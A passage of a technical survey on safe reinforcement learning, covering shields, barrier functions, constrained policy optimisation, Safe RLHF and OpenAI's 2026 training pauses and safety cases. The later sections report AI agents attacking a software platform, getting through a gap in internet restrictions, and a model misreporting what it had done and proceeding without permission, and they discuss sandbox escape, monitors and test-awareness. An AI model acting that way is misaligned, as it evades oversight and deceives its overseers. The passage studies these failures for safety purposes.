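$$L\lambda+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\Big(\frac{2S}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\Big)},$$

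where σ is the measurement noise and S the number of cells. With the settings of their first experiment (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 400 cells), the margin is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below Lλ = 0.08, because the average includes neighbouring cells whose scores may differ.

Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. This guarantee, which again covers every step, requires a known safe start, a known L and moves whose outcomes are certain. The bound on exploration time grows with the number of cells. If 100 measurements per cell are enough and no two cells are more than 38 moves apart, the bound for 400 cells is 38 × 400 × 100, or about 1.5 million moves.

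The algorithm was compared with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, on a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain. Slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe and made up a sixth of the map. The new algorithm needed 0.79 seconds of computing time for exploration, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. It had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one.

Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe cells, compared with 674. The map has only 1,600 cells, about 1,330 of them safe, so the first figure cannot be a count of different cells. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the claim of nearly three times as many safe cells is doubtful. They concede that their method needs more measurements than one based on Gaussian processes, which matters if each measurement uses more of the rover's resources than the computation does.

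An algorithm can also stay safe without modelling the dynamics. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a barrier, a term in the objective that pushes the policy away from the limits of its constraints. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG, explores by making small random changes to the policy's parameters. It chooses its steps so that no update uses up more than half the distance that certainly remains to any limit.

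Under the theorem's assumptions, every policy tried during exploration satisfies all the constraints with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 updates requires a δ of 0.00001.

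## The case for a separate safety filter around the learner

The algorithms in the last section build safety into the learning process, so each new learning method needs a new safety proof. Control engineers often prefer to leave the learner unchanged and add a safety filter that checks each action against a model of the machine. The learner can then be a neural network of any size, even one that nobody understands, because the proof concerns only the filter.

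Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call such a filter a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Its guarantee holds from the first action, however slowly the learner improves, and in every state, not just on average.

### How a shield works

The designer first writes a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". A shield can enforce only rules whose violation can be detected after a finite number of steps, such as "the car never goes over the cliff" or "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". It cannot enforce "the car eventually arrives", because a car still on the road may yet arrive.

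The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment. A program then treats the task as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the system can obey the rule forever, even if the environment always makes the worst move the model allows.

Suppose a car is d cells from a cliff and has a speed between 0 and 3. In each step it can lower its speed by one, hold it or raise it by one, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. The road is wet, so a moving car may slide one cell further. The program works backwards:

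1. It marks every state in which the car could go over the edge in the next step even if it brakes. These are distances of 1 and 2 at speed 2, and distances of 1 to 3 at speed 3.
2. It marks every state from which a braking car could land in a marked state. This adds distances of 4 and 5 at speed 3. For example, a car that brakes to speed 2 from 5 cells away and slides ends up 2 cells from the edge, which is already too close for that speed.
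3. It repeats this until a pass adds nothing, which here happens on the next one.

The car must therefore be at least 1 cell from the edge at speeds 0 and 1, 3 cells at speed 2, and 6 cells at speed 3. If it is 8 cells away at speed 2, holding its speed leaves it 5 or 6 cells away, which is safe. Accelerating would leave it 4 or 5 cells away at speed 3, so the shield blocks this, even though the car could not reach the edge in that step. The learner can still choose between holding and braking.

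This shield needs only the distance and the speed, even if the learner steers by camera images. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the effort needed to build a shield depends on the rule and the coarse model, not on details of the environment that don't affect safety. But the model has to include everything the real environment might do. If the car can slide two cells and the model leaves this out, the shield would let the car get to 6 cells away at speed 3, where it can go over the edge even if it brakes at every step.

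### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 47 papers on filters with hard guarantees and sorted them by what the filter does to an action. Suppose a car can steer between −30° and 30°, but only angles between −6° and 6° are currently safe.

| Method | If the learner proposes 20° | If the learner proposes 3° |
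|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A random safe angle, or a fixed fail-safe action such as 0° | 3° |
| Projection | 6°, the closest safe angle | 3° |
| Masking | 4° | 0.6° |

Masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions. If the learner has a short list of actions, the filter deletes the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the learner's whole range to fit the safe range, so even the harmless 3° action changes. Their formula works only if both ranges are boxes with the same centre.

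The comparison used an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unfiltered learners kept violating the limits even after they stopped improving. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often.

The result favours the simplest method, though only on two small stabilisation tasks. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, and pushing actions to the edge of the safe range often left fewer safe actions for the next step. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened raised performance with both replacement and projection, on average above that of the unfiltered learners.

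### Invariant sets and barrier functions

Filters for continuous systems rely on a control-invariant set, a set of states that the system can always stay in by choosing suitable actions. In the cliff example, it is all the states the program leaves unmarked.

A control barrier function h describes such a set with a formula. It is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under action u, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

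$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\ge 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α, which is zero at zero and increases with h, sets how fast h may fall. At the boundary of the safe set, where h is zero, h may not fall, so the system cannot leave the set.

Take a car that approaches a wall at speed v, is x metres away and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/10, so a suitable barrier function is h = x − v²/10. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration of −5 + 5h/v. At 10 m/s, the filter allows the following:

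| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s², which is full braking |

The condition is linear in the action, so finding the closest allowed action is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues solve such programs in real time to combine safety conditions with performance goals, with cars in mind. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes safety as the "dual" of stability. The Lyapunov functions of the last section show that a system reaches a target, while barrier functions show that it never leaves a set.

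Finding h is the hard part. A formula from school physics was enough for the car, but few machines are that simple. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the continuous version of the marking procedure, is a general method. For each state, it computes the smallest safety margin the system will ever have under the best control and the worst disturbance.

The usual version stores this margin on a grid that, like the one in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. When a system splits into independent parts, its method avoids this limit without approximation by solving each part separately. DeepReach, which *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on, uses deep learning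 instead of a grid. This scales better, but the result is approximate, so someone has to check it before it can support a guarantee.

### PS2-RL: checking safety by simulating an escape

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing the whole set in advance. Their method, PS2-RL, checks only the state the machine is in, by simulating an escape from it:

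1. **Certify a small base set.** Near a steady state, such as driving straight at constant speed, a simple linear controller keeps the machine stable. Standard theory then gives a small region that this controller never leaves.
2. **Learn a backup policy that returns to the base set.** A neural network learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a score of β^N if it arrives safely after N steps and zero if it breaks a limit first. With β = 0.99, arriving after 10 steps scores 0.90 and arriving after 50 scores 0.61, so the network learns to return both safely and fast.
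3. **Simulate the backup from the current state.** If the simulated path stays within the limits for a fixed time T and ends in the base set, the current state is safe.
4. **Train the policy for the actual task with a projection layer.** This layer changes each proposed action to the closest one that keeps the escape available.

In symbols, the implicit safe set is

$$\mathcal{C}_T=\{x:\ \Phi(x,t)\in\mathcal{S}\ \text{for all } 0\le t\le T,\ \text{ and }\ \Phi(x,T)\in\mathcal{B}\},$$

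where Φ(x,t) is the state that the backup policy reaches from x after time t, 𝒮 is the set of states within the limits and ℬ is the base set.

Nobody has to verify the learned backup policy, because the simulation tests it again from every state. A bad backup shrinks the safe set but doesn't make it unsafe. In the example with the wall, a car travelling at 10 m/s is safe at any distance above 10 metres if its backup brakes at 5 m/s². If the backup brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car has to stay more than 20 metres away.

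To set up the projection, the filter calculates how changing the current action would alter the safety margins along the simulated path. This gives linear conditions on the action. The backup policy's action always meets them, so in theory the projection always has a solution.

Yun and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the implicit safe set never breaks a limit, whatever the task policy proposes, so the guarantee holds even for an untrained network. In practice, the filter checks the simulated path only at a finite number of points, so the proof also requires sufficiently smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate. The best policy PS2-RL can find may still earn less reward than the best safe policy, because it can use only states from which this particular backup can escape.

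### Results on a unicycle and a quadrotor

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks in which the target path is designed to leave the safe area. In the first, a unicycle with three state variables tries to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but it has to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables tries to fly a vertical loop that reaches a height of 3.5 metres, but it has to stay under a ceiling of 3 metres.

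They compared it with seven baselines, using ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. Two baselines use the learning algorithm SAC, one with a low penalty for violations and one with a high penalty. SAC-Lag and CPO are methods for constrained MDPs, CBF-RL uses a barrier function, and MPS switches to a backup policy when necessary. The seventh baseline is PS2-RL with a backup designed by hand.

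| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lag | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
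| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

On the unicycle, even a perfect driver that followed the curve as far as the lane allowed would have an error of about 0.35 metres over a full cycle, so an error of 0.53 metres is fairly close to the best possible.

SAC with a high penalty was almost as safe as PS2-RL in these tests, and its worst violation on the quadrotor was 4 millimetres. But it has no safety guarantee, and its errors were about twice as large. CBF-RL did poorly on the quadrotor partly because its barrier condition could limit only the thrust and made no use of rotation.

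The comparison between the two versions of PS2-RL is the most informative because they differ only in the backup. From the states that matter for the loop, the learned backup could return safely in 84% of cases and the hand-designed one in 60%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. In a separate unicycle test with a longer simulation time, the learned safe set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set at 5 m/s.

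Yun and colleagues also removed the projection layer from the trained quadrotor policy, and the share of safe episodes fell to zero. The network had not learned to stay below the ceiling without the layer. When they trained a policy without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger.

### Should the projection belong to the policy or the environment?

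The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment. If it proposes steering 20° and the filter changes this to 6°, the learner observes only the result. Alternatively, the filter can be the last layer of the policy, as in PS2-RL, so that training also uses the derivative of the projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches.

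Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both versions. For a common group of algorithms with random policies, the individual updates are also identical. For policies that give a single action in each state, the two versions learn differently because of what they call action aliasing.

In the steering example, the filter changes proposals of 10°, 20° and 30° to 6°, so they all earn the same reward. If the best angle is 2°, these rewards give a learner that proposes 20° no signal to steer less.

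- If the filter is part of the policy, the derivative of the projection is exactly zero in this direction, so the learner gets no signal at all.
- If the filter is part of the environment, the learner relies on its own estimate of each action's value. A perfect estimate would be flat between 6° and 30°, but a real one is imperfect, and its errors can keep the learner moving.

In experiments with the algorithm TD3, putting the filter in the environment usually worked better than putting it in the policy, where several runs failed to converge. Adding a penalty that grows with the size of the correction again encourages the learner to steer less. If the penalty is the square of the correction, a proposal of 20° that is corrected by 14° receives a penalty of 196, while a proposal of 10° that is corrected by 4° receives a penalty of 16.

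With suitable penalties, the better of two versions with the filter in the policy matched or beat the version with the filter in the environment on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. PS2-RL's tests do not show whether the extra computing time is worthwhile, because they compare training through the layer with adding it afterwards. Treating the filter as part of the environment during training might have worked just as well.

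### How far the filter scales

In PS2-RL, the computation needed to simulate the backup and its sensitivities grows with the cube of the number of state variables, whereas the computation for a grid grows exponentially. Each decision on the quadrotor took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls as constraints alongside the ceiling nearly tripled the number of conditions, from 110 to 312, but increased the time per decision by only 32%.

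Ten dimensions is a lot for a method with a certificate, but images and text have far more. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions. Because computation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, handling one would take a billion times as much computation as handling the quadrotor. Even with enough computing power, PS2-RL would need an exact model of how each action changes every pixel, and someone would have to write a formula that defines which pictures are safe.

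Supporters of filters can reply that the filter doesn't need the camera image. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often verify a simpler model with a few variables and treat everything it leaves out as a bounded disturbance. A learner could then use a camera while the filter used ten numbers. But if a perception network estimates one of those numbers, such as the distance to the wall, the guarantee requires the network's error to stay within a known bound. The proof then depends again on part of the large, opaque system.

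PS2-RL also assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic. A gust of wind could carry a real quadrotor off the simulated path. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, camera-based limits and hardware tests to future work. Other filters allow for bounded disturbances, and the methods in the last section can learn unknown dynamics, though at a smaller scale or with weaker guarantees.

Caution also reduces performance. If the model allows for too many possible disturbances, the filter may certify only trivial behaviour, such as staying parked at the side of the road in the case of a car.

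### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this approach to advanced AI systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain about those effects.
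- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

For the quadrotor, these would be the equations of flight, the height of the ceiling, and the check that an escape exists.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million miles without an accident is evidence that a self-driving car is safe only as long as the traffic stays the same, and people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. A system could also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during tests.

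The main objection is that nobody has the world model this requires, which must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For a drone under a ceiling, the model only has to cover physics. But an AI system that writes software or advises a government acts through people, and no equations predict what they will do with its output. The specification is just as difficult to write, since a rule such as "never harm a human" needs formal definitions of harm and causation.

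Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and suggest ways to work without one perfect model. The verifier can work with many possible models and specifications at once, overestimate the possible effects, and give a probability instead of a strict proof. Designers can also define harm separately for each application. Tests also need strong assumptions, above all that the system will face situations similar to those in the tests.

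This reply is convincing for systems with a narrow job, such as controlling a machine, where engineers already have good models. It is weaker for general-purpose systems. A model that allows for every possible reaction to a piece of advice would rule out nearly all advice. If the model leaves something out, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model has missed something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%, and proving a stricter limit would hardly reduce it.

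## The case for scaling with deep learning and securing safety by training and tests

A safety filter needs a model of whatever it controls, and nobody has such a model for a chatbot or a coding agent. Developers of these systems instead train a large neural network, measure how often it causes harm, and change the training until the rate is low enough.

Practitioners who favor scaling deep learning can point to a strong record. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, lists what the method had achieved by 2019, including superhuman play in Go, StarCraft and Dota and the control of complex robots. No theorem had guaranteed that the networks would learn these tasks, and they learned Go despite its 10¹⁷⁰ states. Practitioners conclude that they can also train, test and improve a system's safety long before anyone can prove it.

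### Policy gradients

Many of these systems learn by policy gradients. A neural network gives the probability of each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the policy's average. The advantage measures how much better than that average an action is: A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). In the car example, going slowly once with a cool engine is worth 14.95, while the best policy is worth 15.5, so the advantage of going slowly is −0.55 and training would make that action less likely.

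The advantages describe the policy that collected the data, so they can become inaccurate if one update changes the policy too much. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits the size of each update with the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has a similar effect with less computation, because its objective stops rewarding changes to an action's probability beyond a certain ratio. If that ratio is 1.2 and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, raising that probability above 12% doesn't improve the objective further.

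### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added a cost budget to TRPO. Their algorithm, CPO, goes from the current policy π_k to the next one by solving

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi_k}(\rho)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le b,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

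The first constraint keeps the predicted cost of the new policy within the budget b, and the second keeps the new policy close to the old one. The expectations use actions from the new policy but states that the old policy visited. If a robot learns to drive faster along a corridor, it will reach the staircase at the end more often, and the prediction leaves out those extra visits. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the prediction and the true value are equal at the current policy and have the same gradient there, so the error is small for small steps.

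Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy is at most

$$b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, the second term is 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. For the same ε_c, reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller.

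Achiam and colleagues had also derived an update that is guaranteed to meet the constraint, but its steps would be too small in practice, so they replaced it with CPO. The form of CPO comes from the theory, but the user chooses the step size.

Errors in the estimates can still push a policy over the budget. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which presents a later method of this kind, describes two remedies. If no policy within reach satisfies the constraint, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. It also checks the constraint after every update and shortens the step if necessary. Both remedies depend on the accuracy of the cost estimates.

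### Lagrangian PPO

PPO-Lagrangian is the primal-dual method described earlier for constraints, with a neural network as the policy. It runs PPO on the reward advantage minus a multiplier λ times the cost advantage, and updates λ from the measured cost of the latest episodes.

Ray and colleagues argue that a designer can't work out the right fixed penalty for harm from the safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A budget lets the designer state the requirement directly.

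### Safety Gym

In November 2019, OpenAI released a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the aim with a self-driving car, which should learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and moves on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The dangers are forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and objective has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 tasks with constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

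Each step with an unsafe contact counts as 1 toward a limit, which Ray and colleagues set at 25 per 1,000-step episode. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for ten times as long, with three random seeds per task. The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

| Method | Reward of final policy | Excess over the budget | Unsafe steps during training |
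|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

On a task where PPO averages 75 unsafe steps per episode, an excess of 0.59 means about 55 unsafe steps, more than twice the budget. CPO went over the budget on almost every task, while the Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within it. These results contradict the 2017 results for CPO, and Achiam worked on both papers.

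Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's weaker results to approximation errors. The simpler methods probably cope better partly because their multiplier responds to measured costs and keeps growing while those costs are too high. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so the same error can recur without any correction building up. But Ray and colleagues tuned the methods by hand and left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments used, so the comparison may not show CPO at its best.

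The Lagrangian methods were safer but lost most of the reward. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.51 on the easier level and 0.15 on the harder one. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05, although the same robot learned to walk and reach goals without a constraint.

The constrained robots' speed of learning is encouraging for practitioners. In several Point tasks, they learned useful behaviour from sensor readings in 10,000 episodes, whereas the bound in the theorem for linear MDPs was 10⁹ episodes with just ten features. The tasks are different, and a worst-case bound doesn't predict typical performance, but the gap helps explain why few practitioners consult the bounds.

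The results are less encouraging about safety during learning. A 10-million-step run that kept exactly to the budget throughout would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues concede that agents trained with this type of method must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, and they expected methods that store past data or learn a model to do better.

### How often current methods exceed the budget

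Most researchers now use a successor from 2023, Safety-Gymnasium, which keeps the limit of 25. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual way to compare methods, which is to check which ones keep the expected cost below 25 and then rank those by reward. The paper's method matches or beats the baselines on nearly all the tasks.

A policy can pass this test despite a high cost in a single episode. For example, a policy with zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 240 in the tenth passes because its average is 24. The 2026 method partly addresses this problem by penalising only the cost above a chosen level, in proportion to the excess. With a level of 25, the example policy has an average excess of 21.5, whereas a policy with a cost of 24 in every episode has none. The user can then choose the level that gives the most reward while the average cost stays below 25.

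Other researchers have made the test harder. *SGPC* (2026) evaluates methods on eight tasks with limits of 25, 15 and 5. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for ten established methods, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and reports the probability that a policy is safe. Its summary compares methods on reward only if that probability is at least 50%, a threshold that would be too low for aviation or medicine.

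In Yun and colleagues' tests of safety filters, CPO and the Lagrangian method SAC-Lag broke a limit in 30% to 70% of episodes when run without a filter, depending on the task. The rates are probably lower in ordinary use, because those tasks deliberately make the target conflict with the limits.

On some tasks, agents still have to choose between safety and usefulness. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents two methods that substantially reduce cost on Safety-Gymnasium and still earn competitive rewards. But on CarButton, where a car has to press the right buttons among moving obstacles, one of the methods, when run with a fixed multiplier, either exceeded the cost limit or lost nearly all its reward.

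Newer benchmarks also test more kinds of constraint. *CRAX* (2026), for example, limits collisions, speed, height, which limbs may touch the ground, and where the robot may move. All of these are easy to measure in a simulator, unlike the harm done by a sentence.

### From robots to language models

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action adds the next word or part of a word.

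Ray and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that researchers could learn cost functions from human data in the same way. They expected a rule such as "do not strike a human" to carry over between tasks better than a reward would, since it applies whatever the robot is building. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the idea to language models. They collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, so that people did not have to weigh the two against each other in a single choice. One set trains a reward model R and the other a cost model C. For prompts x and answers y, the problem is then

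$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d.$$

Training alternates between the language model and the multiplier:

1. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward and cost models each score a whole answer, so both scores arrive only at its end.
2. PPO updates the language model, using the reward advantage and λ times the cost advantage.
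3. A moving average of recent cost scores serves as the estimate of the expected cost in the update of λ.

The method also discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference model π_ref. Dai and colleagues split this penalty evenly between reward and cost and divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. For one answer, the combined score is

$$\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

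At λ = 0 only helpfulness counts, at λ = 1 helpfulness and cost count equally, and at λ = 9 cost has 90% of the weight. The weight on staying close to the reference model is the same at every λ, so a period of high cost can't make it negligible.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a related dataset paper, tests Lagrangian PPO on Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Training lowered the cost scores of the model's answers to red-team prompts, which are written to provoke harmful answers. But these scores came from the same kind of fixed cost model that guides the training. The lower scores therefore show that the optimisation worked, and are weaker evidence that people would find the answers less harmful.

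The constraint also applies only to the average over prompts, so a model can meet it and still occasionally give out a recipe for a poison.

### Stricter constraints for language models

Chittepu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even this average limit. Their method requires the model to meet the limit with high probability. In a simple test of this kind, cost scores lie between 0 and 1, and the developer scores one answer to each of 10,000 new prompts. The measured average must be at least about 0.012 below the limit for the developer to be 95% sure that the true average is within it. This guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores on prompts like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover harms that the cost model misses or other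 kinds of questions from users.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier. This can work if the penalty applies only to cost above the budget. In the earlier example with two actions, taking the risk more than 25% of the time adds 0.6 in reward per unit of extra cost. A penalty of 1 per unit of excess would outweigh that gain, so the learner would stop at 25% without oscillating. The penalty only has to be larger than the correct multiplier, but the designer doesn't know that value in advance.

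*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also accept images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. It also describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. RAD's constraint could rule out a policy that is harmless on most prompts but disastrous on a few.

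### Pauses in OpenAI's training in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

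The next pause was in training itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company cited its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study model behaviour and test its safeguards.

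Throughout training, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that a model acts as intended and responds to human oversight. It has also changed its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks. The August post mentions neither a cost budget nor a multiplier, so the approach it describes differs from the constrained methods above.

Much of the effort goes into monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for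 an hour after a concern is detected, whereas the quadrotor's safety filter checked each action in under a millisecond.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Later that month it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), this model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. The tests revealed the problem before release, as practitioners hope they will, but the training meant to remove it had not done so.

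### The proposal for safety cases

On 29 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) mainly discusses the decision to deploy a model, whereas OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning during development.

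The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

- Agents and human reviewers should clean the training tasks, so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. Graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training could teach the model to hide its intentions there.
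- Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which training may not continue.
- Before relying on a sandbox, a closed computing environment for the model, developers should attack it with partly trained versions of their strongest models.
- Monitors should be able to pause a run automatically, and records of what agents did should be impossible to alter.

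OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he doubts they would be enough. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. It also recommended training the most advanced models without live internet access.

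### What a safety case adds to a theorem

A theorem guarantees its conclusion only when its assumptions hold, so a safety case that uses one must also argue that they hold for the real system and that whatever the argument leaves out doesn't matter much. For example, Yun and colleagues' theorem shows that a quadrotor with known dynamics stays below its ceiling. A safety case for a real quadrotor could include that theorem, but would also need measurements of wind, sensor errors and delays.

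For a large language model, almost all the evidence for safety has to come from tests. A safety case for a training run might include the claims that the model can't leave its sandbox, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff could stop it in time. Suppose we estimate from tests that the sandbox fails in one run out of 100 and the monitors miss one escape out of 20. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run out of 2,000. But a model capable enough to break out may also be capable enough to avoid detection. If the monitors miss every such escape, an undetected escape happens in one run out of 100. Testing the sandbox and the monitors separately can't show which figure is right.

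Tests also provide little evidence about rare events. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.3% of similar cases. That could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This bound also holds only if real use resembles the trials, which was not true of the long-running model in July.

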